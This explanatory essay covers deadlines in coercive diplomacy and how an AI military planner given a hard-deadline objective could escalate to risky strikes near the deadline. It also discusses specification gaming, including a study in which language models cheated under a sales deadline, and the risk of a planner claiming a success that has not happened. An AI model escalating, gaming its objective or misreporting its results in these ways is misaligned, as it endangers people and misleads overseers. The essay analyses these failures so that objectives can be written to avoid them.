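# Deadlines in coercive objectives for AI planners: late escalation, early claims of success and softer alternatives

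## Why must a threat that demands action carry a deadline?

Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to influence what an adversary does. The state or group under pressure is called the target. Deterrence is coercion that keeps the target from doing something, such as invading a neighbor. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is coercion that makes the target do something, or undo something it has already done, such as seizing territory. An ultimatum is a demand with a time limit and a threatened penalty for refusal.

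Armed forces have begun to use AI systems in planning, and such a system needs a written statement of what counts as success. If the political aim includes a date, that statement probably will too. A planner, meaning an AI system that chooses or recommends the coercing side's actions in pursuit of a stated objective, then works toward a result that has to exist by a certain day. Whether the deadline pushes the planner toward more dangerous actions in the last days, or toward reporting a success that has not happened, depends partly on how people write it. Why a threat should have a deadline at all is an older question that applies to threats in general.

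### Who has to move first

Schelling (1966) traced the difference between deterrence and compellence to timing and initiative in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A state that wants to deter, for example, lays a minefield or announces that it will defend a border, then waits, leaving any first move to the target. A state that wants to compel must start an action that will stop or become harmless only if the target gives way. In Schelling's illustration, a driver who parks across a road deters, because another driver would have to cause any collision. A driver who wants the parked car gone must drive at it too fast to brake in time, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash.

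The timing of the punishment also differs. A deterring state punishes only if the target acts, but a compelling state often has to start punishing first and continue until the target acts, since beginning an action is often the only convincing way to commit to it. The compelling state must therefore be able to bear its own action for as long as the pressure takes to work.

A deterrent threat needs no deadline because the deterring state gets what it wants every day that nothing happens. It would prefer never to impose the penalty, and does so only when the target crosses the line. Waiting even strengthens the arrangement, because each quiet day confirms the unspoken promise that the target will come to no harm if it stays back. A compellent threat demands action, so the target is refusing for as long as it does nothing. It can keep putting off compliance until tomorrow if delay does it no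 harm. "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," Schelling wrote, and compared a demand without one to an advance that covers ever smaller fractions of the remaining distance. Such an advance never arrives, so nobody at the border has a reason to leave.

### How much time to give

Schelling warns about the length of the deadline: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." The lower limit depends on how long the target needs to comply. Troops need ships, orders have to travel, and a government may have to persuade its own generals. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction to the subject for military officers, Biddle concludes that a coercer who allows too little time all but guarantees its own failure. The upper limit depends mostly on the coercer, because a blockade or bombing campaign eventually becomes too expensive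 or risky to continue, but pressure can also last so long that the target has nothing left to lose.

The timing of the coercer's action has to match the time the target needs to comply. Schelling wrote, using crises of his day as examples, that it would make no sense to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month, or to plan six weeks of bombing in North Vietnam that will stop once the Vietcong have been quiet for six months. If a withdrawal takes three weeks and the coercer can keep up its pressure for only two, no deadline will work, and the demand has to change. Schelling thought that intense crises can typically end only on terms the target can meet quickly, so the coercer may have to accept a pledge or take hostages in place of good behavior that would take months to observe.

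Schelling gave an example that supports a looser reading of the rule that compellence needs a deadline. In June 1945 French forces held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies. President Truman notified Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it had left. In Schelling's account, the message contained no date, and it worked. The French depended entirely on those supplies, so holding out became harder as their stocks shrank. Blockades work in the same way. They do little damage in the first days, but the damage builds for as long as the target holds out. The argument about tomorrow therefore shows only that delay must harm the target, not that all the harm must fall on a single day. A fixed date is the simplest way to make delay harmful and the easiest to write down, which is much of its appeal when the instruction is for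 a machine.

### From decision support to a planner

Armed forces already use AI heavily to prepare military decisions, though officials say that people still make them. The most prominent system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, merges intelligence and other data for US commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that the Pentagon's AI chief credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Poland has now bought Maven too, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) described a language model that the French Army built for its staff officers. A January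 strategy memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, calls for AI agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to attacking it). A separate project in the memorandum is to move deterrence from static postures toward "dynamic pressure". In July, Army scientists took an experimental program that generates and compares courses of action to a large field exercise. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) presents the program as help for soldiers and not a replacement for them. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* likewise promises options within seconds but leaves every decision to commanders. A planner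 that steers a coercive campaign from day to day toward a stated objective is a projection from these uses, and none of these sources describes one in service.

Suppose a target state has occupied an island. Schelling listed such an occupation among the cases where stopping something already under way has the timing problems of compellence. The coercing government gives its planner ten days to make the target withdraw. Each day the planner either keeps up steady pressure, which wears the target down slowly and carries little danger, or orders a strike, which may end the occupation at once but may also start a general war. The target can leave on any of the ten days or stay through all of them.

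### Turning the aim into an objective

Someone has to translate what the government wants into an objective, a rule that scores outcomes. Even ordinary orders are hard to translate. Amar Marathe, who manages the planning program at the Army Research Laboratory, considers it a major scientific challenge to communicate intent clearly to machines across a dispersed team of soldiers and systems.

The usual vocabulary for objectives comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act from numerical feedback. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A reward is a number that measures how good an action was in a given situation, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. The horizon is the period over which rewards count. *Statistical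 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems that continue indefinitely from those with a predetermined number of steps. A language model given a written objective may get no numerical reward while it works, but the instruction can still specify which results count and until when.

Deterrence suits an objective with no end date. Suppose the target has not yet landed on the island and the aim is to keep it away. An observer can check every day, indefinitely, whether an attack has occurred, and the planner receives 1 for each day without one and 0 from the day of an attack onward. Endless rewards of 1 would add up to infinity, so designers commonly multiply each day's reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every day that passes before it. With a factor of 0.99, permanent peace is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The peace still to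 come is worth the same 100 on day 10 and on day 1,000, because the planner never has less time left than it had the day before.

Once the target has landed, the aim becomes "the target has withdrawn by day 10". This objective pays nothing on the first nine days and either 1 or 0 on the tenth. It contains a hard deadline, a fixed time after which compliance counts for nothing. Since the total can only be 1 or 0, its expected value is simply the probability that the target is gone by day 10:

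expected reward = 1 × P(withdrawn by day 10) + 0 × P(not withdrawn by day 10) = P(withdrawn by day 10)

The planner ranks every course of action by that one probability, so it rates patient pressure and bombardment equally if they are equally likely to clear the island in time. A withdrawal on day 11 is worth no more than an occupation that lasts for decades. The probability may well be low. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies in which the political scientist Alexander Downes concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. A planner with this objective should therefore often expect to reach the last days before its deadline with the target still in place.

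A competent official might write an objective this bare because its success is easy to check. Biddle points out that everyone can see when compellence has worked, because the target has to perform a visible act. When no attack occurs, however, nobody can tell from its absence whether the threat prevented it or the target had no plan to attack. Withdrawal by a date therefore looks like one of the few political aims that a machine can check. A more careful author would add a penalty for starting a war. This would improve the objective, since Schelling placed both the reward for successful compellence and the disaster of a failed attempt at the end, and the bare objective includes only the reward. But the reward would still drop between day 10 and day 11, and the planner would still have to weigh the risk of war against the loss of everything it could earn.

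That drop is much larger than the one an ordinary preference for speed produces. In an example from Murphy, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, a difference of 0.02. If there were a hard deadline at step 15, the slower agent would lose the entire reward.

The date in the ultimatum gives the target a reason not to delay, whereas the date in the objective affects the planner. A cabinet that sees the target loading its ships on day 10 can allow two more days, and may be very pleased with the result. A planner whose horizon ends on day 10 gains nothing from those two days, however promising they look. It also has to track the date in a way that a deterrent planner does not. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general result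 that, with a fixed horizon, the best policy usually depends on the time step as well as on the situation. The same garrison on the same island with the same supplies can therefore call for one action on day 2 and another on day 9.

Specification gaming means meeting the literal wording of an objective without producing the result its author wanted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. One of the paper's eight test settings has a deadline. A language model acts as a salesperson on the last day of the quarter, with its quota unmet and too few valid sales to reach it. Its emails offer ways to cheat, such as recording a colleague's sale as its own or confirming a sale with too large a discount. Every frontier model in the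 study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings, and the sales task had one of the three highest average rates. Because the quota could not be met honestly, the results cannot show how much of the cheating was due to the deadline. The task still has the same structure as the island objective on day 10, when the system has a number to reach, no time left, and a record that it fills in itself.

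## What do deadlines do when governments use them?

Schelling's argument suggests that a compellent threat should usually name a date, but Sechser (2011) writes in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that explicit deadlines are rare because leaders often prefer to keep their options open in a crisis. Sechser says researchers still have to test whether a firm deadline makes a threat more effective. Testing this is difficult because leaders who name a date have usually decided that their situation suits one.

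### Four forms of pressure

The political scientist Alexander George used the term "coercive diplomacy" for threats meant to make an adversary stop or undo something it has begun. George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* compares seven American attempts at it and distinguishes four forms, which differ mainly in how much time pressure they put on the target.

An explicit ultimatum sets a deadline and carries a threat credible and severe enough to make compliance look like the better choice. A tacit ultimatum creates the same urgency without a stated deadline, for example by putting forces on alert or cutting off something the target cannot do without for long. In the "gradual turning of the screw", the coercer warns at the outset that pressure will rise step by step, but sets no deadline and does not threaten a sudden jump to decisive force. With "try and see", the coercer takes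 one step and waits for the target's reaction before deciding on another.

The government that wants its island back could use any of these forms. It could demand withdrawal by day 10 and threaten to bombard the garrison, or send an invasion fleet on a ten-day voyage without stating a deadline. It could announce a blockade that tightens every week, or close one port and see what happens. Only the explicit ultimatum contains a date that an official can copy into a planner's objective. With the other forms, someone has to decide what the planner should count as success, and when.

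Governments also switch from one form of coercion to another during a crisis, sometimes without intending to. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations began by gradually tightening economic sanctions. In late November it switched to an ultimatum that gave Iraq until January 15, 1991. At first this was only the earliest date the coalition might attack, and the contest over who would back down was supposed to start then. As January 15 approached, it came to look like a deadline for compliance.

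### What a time limit adds, and what it risks

The main argument for a deadline is the urgency Schelling wanted it to create. The United States used an explicit or tacit ultimatum in four of the seven cases. Coercion clearly succeeded in two of them, the Laos crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis, but the attempts against Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990–91 ended in war. Of the three attempts without an ultimatum, the one against North Vietnam in 1965 failed, and those against Libya and Nicaragua had ambiguous results.

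George and Simons therefore include the target's sense of urgency among the four conditions that seem to matter most, along with its belief that the coercer cares more about the outcome, its fear of escalation, and clear terms for a settlement. But they doubt that success requires an ultimatum. In both successful cases President Kennedy also limited the demand and offered substantial concessions, and during the missile crisis he slowed events to give diplomacy time to work. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of the time limit from that of the concessions.

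Setting a deadline is risky because the target may think the coercer is bluffing and let the date pass. The coercer then has to decide whether to carry out a threat it may have hoped never to act on. President Johnson may have avoided giving North Vietnam an ultimatum in 1965 because he did not want to have to order all-out air attacks that could bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. A target may also believe the threat but refuse anyway because its leaders would find compliance humiliating or politically ruinous. George and Simons think this probably contributed to Saddam Hussein's refusal in 1991.

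More dangerously, the target may take the threat seriously and attack first. In late July 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan while demanding that it leave China. Japan's armed forces depended on American oil, so the embargo worked as a tacit ultimatum. The Japanese government decided to go to war by early December unless Washington softened its demands. Truman also used a dwindling supply to press the French to leave the Aosta Valley, and they left. George and Simons attribute the 1941 outcome above all to the size of the demand, which would have required Japan to give up its conquests and its ambition to dominate the region. Time pressure forced Japan's leaders to choose, and they saw a very risky war as the only acceptable option.

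Finally, the target may comply just enough to weaken the threat. Before the January 1991 deadline, American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal from Kuwait. Journalists called this the administration's "nightmare scenario", because a token concession might have eased the pressure on Iraq and let it keep some of its gains. Officials planned for it in detail, but Iraq made no such announcement. A planner that has to report whether the island is clear on day 10 would face the same difficulty if half the garrison left on day 9.

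### How often ultimatums succeed

In *The use and utility of ultimata in coercive diplomacy*, Sweijs argues against the common view, supported by these risks, that ultimatums are dangerous. The argument draws on a new dataset of 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020, including Japanese ultimatums to China in the 1930s, the Berlin crises of the Cold War, and the demands of a Saudi-led coalition on Qatar in 2017. HCSS, the Dutch research institute where Sweijs works, specifies that the punishment threatened in an ultimatum must be violent. It reports that targets complied in almost half of the cases and that coercers got what they demanded in most of the episodes that escalated.

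Sweijs sorts ultimatums into four types: the dictate, the conditional war declaration, the bluff and the brinkmanship ultimatum. In the ordinary sense of these words, a dictate imposes terms on a party in no position to refuse, a conditional war declaration announces a war that only compliance can prevent, and a bluff is a threat the government does not intend to carry out. Brinkmanship means deliberately letting the risk of war grow for both sides until one gives in. A target's reasons to comply differ greatly between these types, so a government cannot use the overall rate of almost half to predict how its own ultimatum will turn out.

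The finding about escalated episodes is also weaker support for ultimatums than it first appears, because a coercer can achieve its demands after escalation either when the target gives in or by taking what it wanted by force. Sechser records these outcomes separately, as compliance and compulsion. Iraq rejected the demand to leave Kuwait, and the coalition then drove its forces out, so Sechser codes a failed threat followed by successful compulsion. That outcome is a failure for a government that made the threat to avoid a war. Under the bare objective "the target has withdrawn by day 10", a withdrawal scores 1 whether the target complied or was forced out.

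Sechser's dataset covers 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. Sweijs's dataset is the same size by coincidence. In each of Sechser's cases, one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation in some material way, and backed the demand with a threat of force. The threat did not have to include a deadline. Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. This is slightly above the 35 percent that Downes derived from earlier studies, and slightly below Sweijs's figure for threats that all had deadlines.

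The gap between 41 percent and almost half is too small to attribute to deadlines. The two collections cover different years and apply different rules. For instance, Sechser's rate leaves out partial compliance, and his dataset excludes threats between states already at war. Some of the threats in his dataset also had deadlines, so comparing the two totals does not compare threats with deadlines to threats without them.

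Sechser found a much larger difference when the coercer mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers after making its threat. It obtained full compliance in 81 of 162 such episodes (50 percent), compared with 6 of 48 (12.5 percent) without such a demonstration. George thought visible preparations were one way a coercer could convey urgency without naming a date. But they also show resolve, and states may mobilize mainly when they care a lot about the result, so the comparison cannot establish what the preparations themselves achieved.

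Other patterns in the same data show that simple comparisons can be a poor guide to policy. Coercers succeeded 36 percent of the time when they spent more on their armed forces than their targets, and 60 percent of the time when they spent less. Sechser suggests that a target facing a powerful coercer worries more about its reputation and so has more reason to stand firm. Another possibility is that powerful states more often demand things that no target would give up willingly, whereas weak states threaten only when they have a good chance of success.

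### States choose when to issue an ultimatum

The same problem affects any success rate for ultimatums. Because of Johnson's decision in 1965, a case in which an ultimatum might well have failed is not recorded as an ultimatum. If many leaders are as cautious, the recorded rate overstates how often ultimatums would succeed if governments set deadlines routinely. The rate could also be too low, because some governments turn to an ultimatum only after milder pressure has failed, as the coalition did against Iraq, and some want the target to refuse. Sechser cites Austria, which sent Serbia an ultimatum in July 1914 in the hope that a rejection would justify a war.

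Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, use a mathematical model of this choice to ask whether a long negotiation can produce a better result than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the model, two countries dispute a prize worth 1. One of them knows how well it would do in a war, and the other does not know this.

Some invented numbers show why it cannot. Suppose a weak target would get 0.2 from a war and a strong one 0.5, and the coercer cannot tell which it is facing. Patient bargaining might seem to let the coercer find out and offer each target just enough. But if strong targets received better terms, a weak target would bargain exactly as they do. Every target that settles must therefore receive the same terms, which leaves the coercer with two sensible offers. If it offers 0.5, both kinds of target accept and it keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2,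 or a shade more, only a weak target accepts. Suppose that both kinds are equally likely, and that war against a strong target is worth 0.3 to the coercer. The lower offer then yields on average:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

This is more than 0.5, so the coercer makes the lower offer and accepts an even chance of war. A more elaborate negotiation could at best match this result, and would then carry the same risk of war. If governments bargain as well as they can, observers should therefore find no link between ultimatums and war. Fey and Kenkel tested this against data on international crises. Crises with an ultimatum were slightly less likely to end in war than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

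This finding supports Sweijs against the view that an ultimatum is reckless in itself, but it does not show that a deadline is safe, because an ultimatum in the model is a final offer, not a time limit. Fey and Kenkel also assume that how the countries bargain does not change what a war would be worth to them. This excludes surprise attacks, where the side that strikes first does better, so we can learn little from the model about decisions like Japan's in 1941. The model also assumes that the coercer is free to choose its method, but an official who gives a planner a deadline only because the template has a field for one has not made that choice.

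### Concessions tend to come late

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter sets the deadline. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports on games in which pairs of anonymous players had several minutes to agree on how to divide a prize. If they did not agree in time, neither received anything. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changes to the games affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

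The theoretical result is quite different when the parties lose something by waiting. In the versions of their model with such losses, Fey and Kenkel find that bargaining ends in the first round, with either a settlement or a war. The laboratory players lost nothing by waiting until just before time ran out, and each could hope that the other would give in first. But a blockade harms its target every day the target waits.

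Players in a laboratory bargain over small sums and can agree in a second, whereas a garrison that decides on day 9 to leave may still be loading its ships on day 10. But the target of a government's deadline has the same incentive to wait, which changes how a planner should interpret its silence.

Suppose that 40 out of every 100 targets would leave the island within ten days if the planner kept up steady pressure, a share close to Sechser's overall rate of compliance. If those 40 left at an even pace of four a day, 32 would have left by the end of day 8. Of the 68 remaining, 8 would still leave in time, so the chance that any one of them would do so is 8/68, or 12 percent. If instead only 10 left in the first eight days and the other 30 left in the last two, 90 targets would remain at the end of day 8, and the chance would be 30/90, or 33 percent.

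In both cases, the planner sees eight days of pressure and a garrison that has not moved. If it assumes concessions come at an even pace, it will treat the lack of movement as a refusal and may order a strike on day 9. If concessions actually come late, a third of those strikes would hit a garrison that was about to withdraw. Striking just before the deadline might also prevent the withdrawal, since leaders who were ready to leave quietly may find it humiliating to leave under fire.

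A target that expected the strike on day 8 would have reason to treat that day as the real deadline and might leave earlier. But if it relies on the published ultimatum, it will believe it has two more days.

### American deadlines to Iran in the summer of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. By the summer, the two main issues between Washington and Tehran were Iran's nuclear program and the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Over the next two months, the United States set several kinds of deadlines, only some of which resembled ultimatums.

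The United States and Iran concluded a memorandum of understanding on June 17, though Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) dates it to June 18. According to Associated Press' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026), it called for a halt to all military operations and the reopening of the strait. It also gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a permanent end to the war and settle the nuclear dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* explained that the window could be extended and that its expiry was not supposed to end the ceasefire automatically. The memorandum therefore set a time limit for both sides but, unlike an ultimatum, threatened no penalty for missing it.

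The arrangement broke down long before the 60 days ended. A week after the signing, Iran began firing on vessels using a route along Oman's coast that Iran did not control. US forces struck Iran on July 7 and 8, citing attacks on commercial ships, and Iran fired on American facilities in several neighboring countries. President Trump said on July 8 that the memorandum was over. On July 11 the United States began a longer campaign of strikes.

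On July 14, Trump made a threat much closer to an ultimatum, with a demand, a penalty and an approximate date. He said the United States would destroy Iran's power plants and bridges "next week" unless Iran negotiated, according to AFP's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026). But when an interviewer asked how long the current strikes would last, he said they would continue until he decided it was enough.

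On July 15, a reporter asked Trump whether Iran had a deadline before the attacks on its bridges. "I don't like giving deadlines," he said, according to ANI's *They Better Behave* (2026), adding that the Iranians "know the story". In George's terms, Trump had moved within a day from something like an explicit ultimatum to something like a tacit one.

**July 23.** The campaign continued into the week Trump had named and ended after 13 consecutive nights. Xinhua reported that Trump repeatedly said afterward that talks were under way, while Tehran denied that any were taking place or planned. The two governments therefore disagreed publicly about whether Iran had done what the threat demanded.

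The 60-day window closed on August 17 without an agreement. Saudi and Turkish media reported an extension, the Turkish report citing sources in Pakistan's government, but a senior Iranian official told reporters that nobody was discussing one. Trump indicated that he did not expect to extend the memorandum (Brest, 2026, *Trump indicates US won't seek MOU extension after expiration*). *Trump’s 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on* (Stephen N R, 2026), relaying reporting by *The New York Times*, noted that Iran no longer considered the deadline relevant and that no American strikes had been publicly reported since late July.

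Iran and the United States were fighting over the strait within three weeks of signing, and each insisted that the other act first. Washington wanted Iran to reopen the strait before the United States met further commitments, while Tehran wanted the release of frozen assets and other steps it said the United States had promised. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the failure of the talks on the length or softness of the 60-day window. The case also falls outside Sechser's dataset, which excludes threats between states at war, so his success rate offers little guidance here.

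By the time the window closed, the United States had restored its naval blockade and its sanctions on Iranian oil, and the Treasury was promising more financial pressure. This resembled George's gradual turning of the screw. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told *The New York Times* that each side hoped to get more from a deal by waiting, because it expected the other to become more desperate within days or weeks. Ten days later, PBS News' *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) reported that there was still no way out in sight.

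## Why would a planner with a fixed deadline escalate at the end?

A planner with the objective "the target has withdrawn by day 10" gains nothing from a withdrawal after day 10. This hardly matters on day 2, when pressure still has plenty of time to work, but by day 9 it can mean that a dangerous action scores highest. By contrast, when the 60-day window for a deal with Iran closed in August 2026, the United States could let the date pass and continue its blockade and sanctions.

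### Working backward from day 10

Suppose that each day of steady pressure makes the target leave the island with probability 0.1 and never starts a war. A strike makes the target leave with probability 0.3. With probability 0.2 it starts a general war, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. With probability 0.5 it changes nothing, and the planner chooses again the next day. The reward is 1 if the target leaves within the ten days and 0 otherwise. A target that decides to leave does so the same day, and the planner cannot claim a withdrawal that has not happened.

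These numbers are only illustrative. With them, ten days of pressure alone would succeed 65 percent of the time, well above the 41 percent that Sechser found for compellent threats in general.

The value of an action on day 1 depends on what the planner would do on day 2, which depends on what it would do on day 3, and so on. The calculation, called backward induction, therefore starts on the last day, when there are no later actions to consider, and works back to the first.

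If the island is still occupied on day 10, pressure has a 0.1 chance of earning the reward and a strike has a 0.3 chance. The risk of war does not count against the strike, because the planner scores 0 whether the day ends in war or with the island still occupied. The planner therefore strikes, so reaching day 10 with the island still occupied has an expected score of 0.30.

On day 9, either action may work at once. If it does not, and there is no war, the planner goes on to day 10, which is worth 0.30:

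pressure: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37

strike: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45

The planner strikes again, and reaching day 9 is worth 0.45. The same calculation gives the values for the earlier days.

| Day | Days left | Value of pressure | Value of a strike | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Strike |
| 9 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.45 | Strike |
| 8 | 3 | 0.505 | 0.525 | Strike |
| 7 | 4 | 0.5725 | 0.5625 | Pressure |
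| 6 | 5 | 0.615 | 0.586 | Pressure |
| 1 | 10 | 0.773 | 0.674 | Pressure |

The best plan is to keep up the pressure for seven days and strike on the last three. To see why the switch comes where it does, let V be the value of reaching the next day with the target still in place. A strike is better when

0.3 + 0.5V > 0.1 + 0.9V, which means V < 0.5

Compared with pressure, a strike raises the chance of success today by 0.2 but lowers the chance of getting another try tomorrow by 0.4. A strike is therefore better only if another try is worth less than half the full reward. On day 7, another try is worth 0.525, so the planner waits. On day 8, it is worth 0.45, so the planner strikes. The only difference between the two days is the number of days left. The garrison is just as strong on day 8, and a strike is just as likely to start a war.

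### What the strikes achieve

The target outlasts seven days of pressure with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the planner strikes in a little under half of all cases. If the planner reaches day 8, the risk of war from then on is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall risk of war of about 17 percent.

| Policy | Target leaves in time | General war | Target still there, no war |
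|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure every day | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Pressure for seven days, then strikes | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Strikes every day | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |

Compared with pressure alone, the planner gains 12 percentage points of success and adds 17 points of war risk. Pressure alone would have passed the same 77 percent chance of success by day 15, with no war. The strike on day 8 adds even more war risk for each point of success. If the planner struck only on days 9 and 10, its chance of success from day 8 would be 50.5 percent and the risk of war 27 percent. Striking on day 8 as well raises these to 52.5 and 35 percent. Few governments would accept eight more points of war risk for two more points of success, but the extra strike scores higher under the objective because a war and an occupied island both score 0.

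With no deadline and no discounting, the planner never strikes. Pressure is certain to work eventually, so V is 1. A strike would be worth only 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, because it might start a war, which is the only thing that can prevent success.

More general results fit this contrast. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that with unlimited time to reach a goal and finitely many situations and actions, some best strategy always takes the same action in the same situation. With a time limit, the best policy that ignores the clock can do strictly worse than one that takes the time into account, according to *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020). On the island, constant pressure succeeds 65 percent of the time and constant strikes 60 percent, while the planner that counts the days succeeds 77 percent of the time.

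A fixed deadline gives a planner a reason to change its behavior as the date approaches, but a steady preference for speed does not. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tests in which researchers collect data until the evidence against a hypothesis is strong enough to reject it. It treats each observation as a bet and the accumulated winnings as the evidence. If a rejection is worth 1 up to a fixed step and nothing afterward, the best bet depends on both the time and the winnings so far. If the value instead shrinks by a constant percentage at each step, an early rejection is still worth more, but a constant bet is approximately best.

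### How an investor's risk grows as time runs out

The island planner can only switch from one action to another, but an investor can put any amount at risk, so we can calculate how quickly the risk should grow. In *Reaching goals by a deadline*, Browne (1999) found the policy that maximizes the probability of having a given sum by a fixed date, for an investor who can move money between stocks and a safe asset at any time. For a single stock with constant average return and volatility, the best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock is above a certain price on a certain date and nothing otherwise. The island objective has the same all-or-nothing payoff.

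Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, write out the policy in a form that shows the role of time. If the safe asset pays no interest, the investor should hold this amount in the stock:

amount in stock = G × φ(Φ⁻¹(z)) / (σ√τ)

Here G is the goal, z is the fraction of it the investor already has, σ is the stock's volatility, and τ is the time left. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the height of the bell curve. The numerator depends only on the goal and how close the investor is to it, so at a given distance from the goal, the amount at risk grows as one over the square root of the time left.

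The square root appears because random gains and losses partly cancel out. In a quarter of the time, the value of a given stake typically moves half as far, so an investor with the same distance left to cover needs twice the stake. Suppose an investor has $50, wants $100, and can buy a stock with a volatility of 20 percent a year. With a year left, the formula gives a stake of about $199, most of it borrowed. If the investor still has $50 with three months left, the stake is $399, and with about three weeks left, it is $798.

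The stock's average return is not in the formula. It affects the investor's chance of success, but in this single-stock case the investor makes the same bet on a mediocre stock as on an excellent one. Unlike the investor's bet, the island planner's choice depends on how well each action works.

Krabichler and Wunsch consider the policy unsuitable for something like a pension. A narrow miss still counts as a miss, so the investor keeps borrowing more as the deadline approaches and ends up either successful or bankrupt. Partial credit may not help much. Krabichler and Wunsch show that an investor who minimizes the expected shortfall should follow the same policy as one who maximizes the probability of success. The policy changes only when the objective penalizes large shortfalls more than proportionally. Giving the island planner credit for each soldier who leaves therefore might not restrain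 it.

Browne's result applies to an investor who can trade continuously and borrow as much as the policy requires. No government can adjust a military campaign continuously, and a strike may change how the target behaves afterward, whereas a small investor's trades do not move the market. The formula therefore cannot be used to predict how fast a coercive campaign would escalate. It does show that late risk-taking does not depend on the numbers in the island example or on having only two actions.

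### Leaders who gamble for political survival

Political scientists have described a similar problem in human leaders. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modeled a chief executive who knows much more about a foreign conflict than the people who can remove him from office. Because those people cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision, they judge him by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat can make a leader continue it when well-informed citizens would want it to end. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection", because the leader would lose office if he stopped now, while fighting on gives him at least some chance of a result that lets him keep it.

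The planner on day 10 is in much the same position. It scores 0 if it does nothing and the target stays, so a war cannot lower its score. Neither the leader nor the planner suffers the full harm of the gamble, which falls on the people they act for.

But a leader can gamble without any fixed date, because stopping means losing office. For the planner, the deadline turns an unfinished campaign into a failure. A planner also has no career to protect, so its late strikes need not be a sign of ambition or fear. The citizens in the model have to judge by results because they lack the leader's information. Whoever writes a planner's objective can instead decide in advance how heavily to penalize war.

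### What late escalation requires

A planner with a fixed deadline escalates at the end only if the dangerous action is more likely than the alternatives to work at once. Rabe and Schewe (2010) proved in *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* that when a system is trying to reach a goal within a time limit and time has almost run out, the best strategy is "greedy": it favors reaching the goal in fewer steps, whatever this does to the chances later on. In the example, strikes come last because they are the planner's fastest means. If a generous offer were more likely than a strike to make the garrison leave on day 10, the same objective would produce a late offer.

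Late escalation also happens only when pressure, the safer action, is better over a long period and strikes are better over a short one. If pressure had no chance of working, the planner would strike from day 1, and if strikes carried no risk of war, it would have no reason to wait. If pressure worked with probability 0.02 a day instead of 0.1, the planner would strike on the last six days, and at 0.2 it would strike only on the last two.

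Finally, the planner escalates late only if the objective penalizes war too lightly. Suppose the planner loses c points if a war starts, and a timely withdrawal is still worth 1 point. It then strikes only when V is below 0.5 × (1 − c). A penalty of 0.5 prevents the strike on day 8 but not those on days 9 and 10, while a penalty of 1 or more prevents them all. Almost any government would consider a general war far worse than a 1-point loss, so an author who sets the penalty honestly can prevent late strikes in this example without changing the deadline.

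This is the best argument against blaming the deadline alone, but it depends on the planner's estimate of the risk. If the planner put the chance of war at 0.05 when it was 0.2, it would still strike on day 10 unless the penalty was at least 4.

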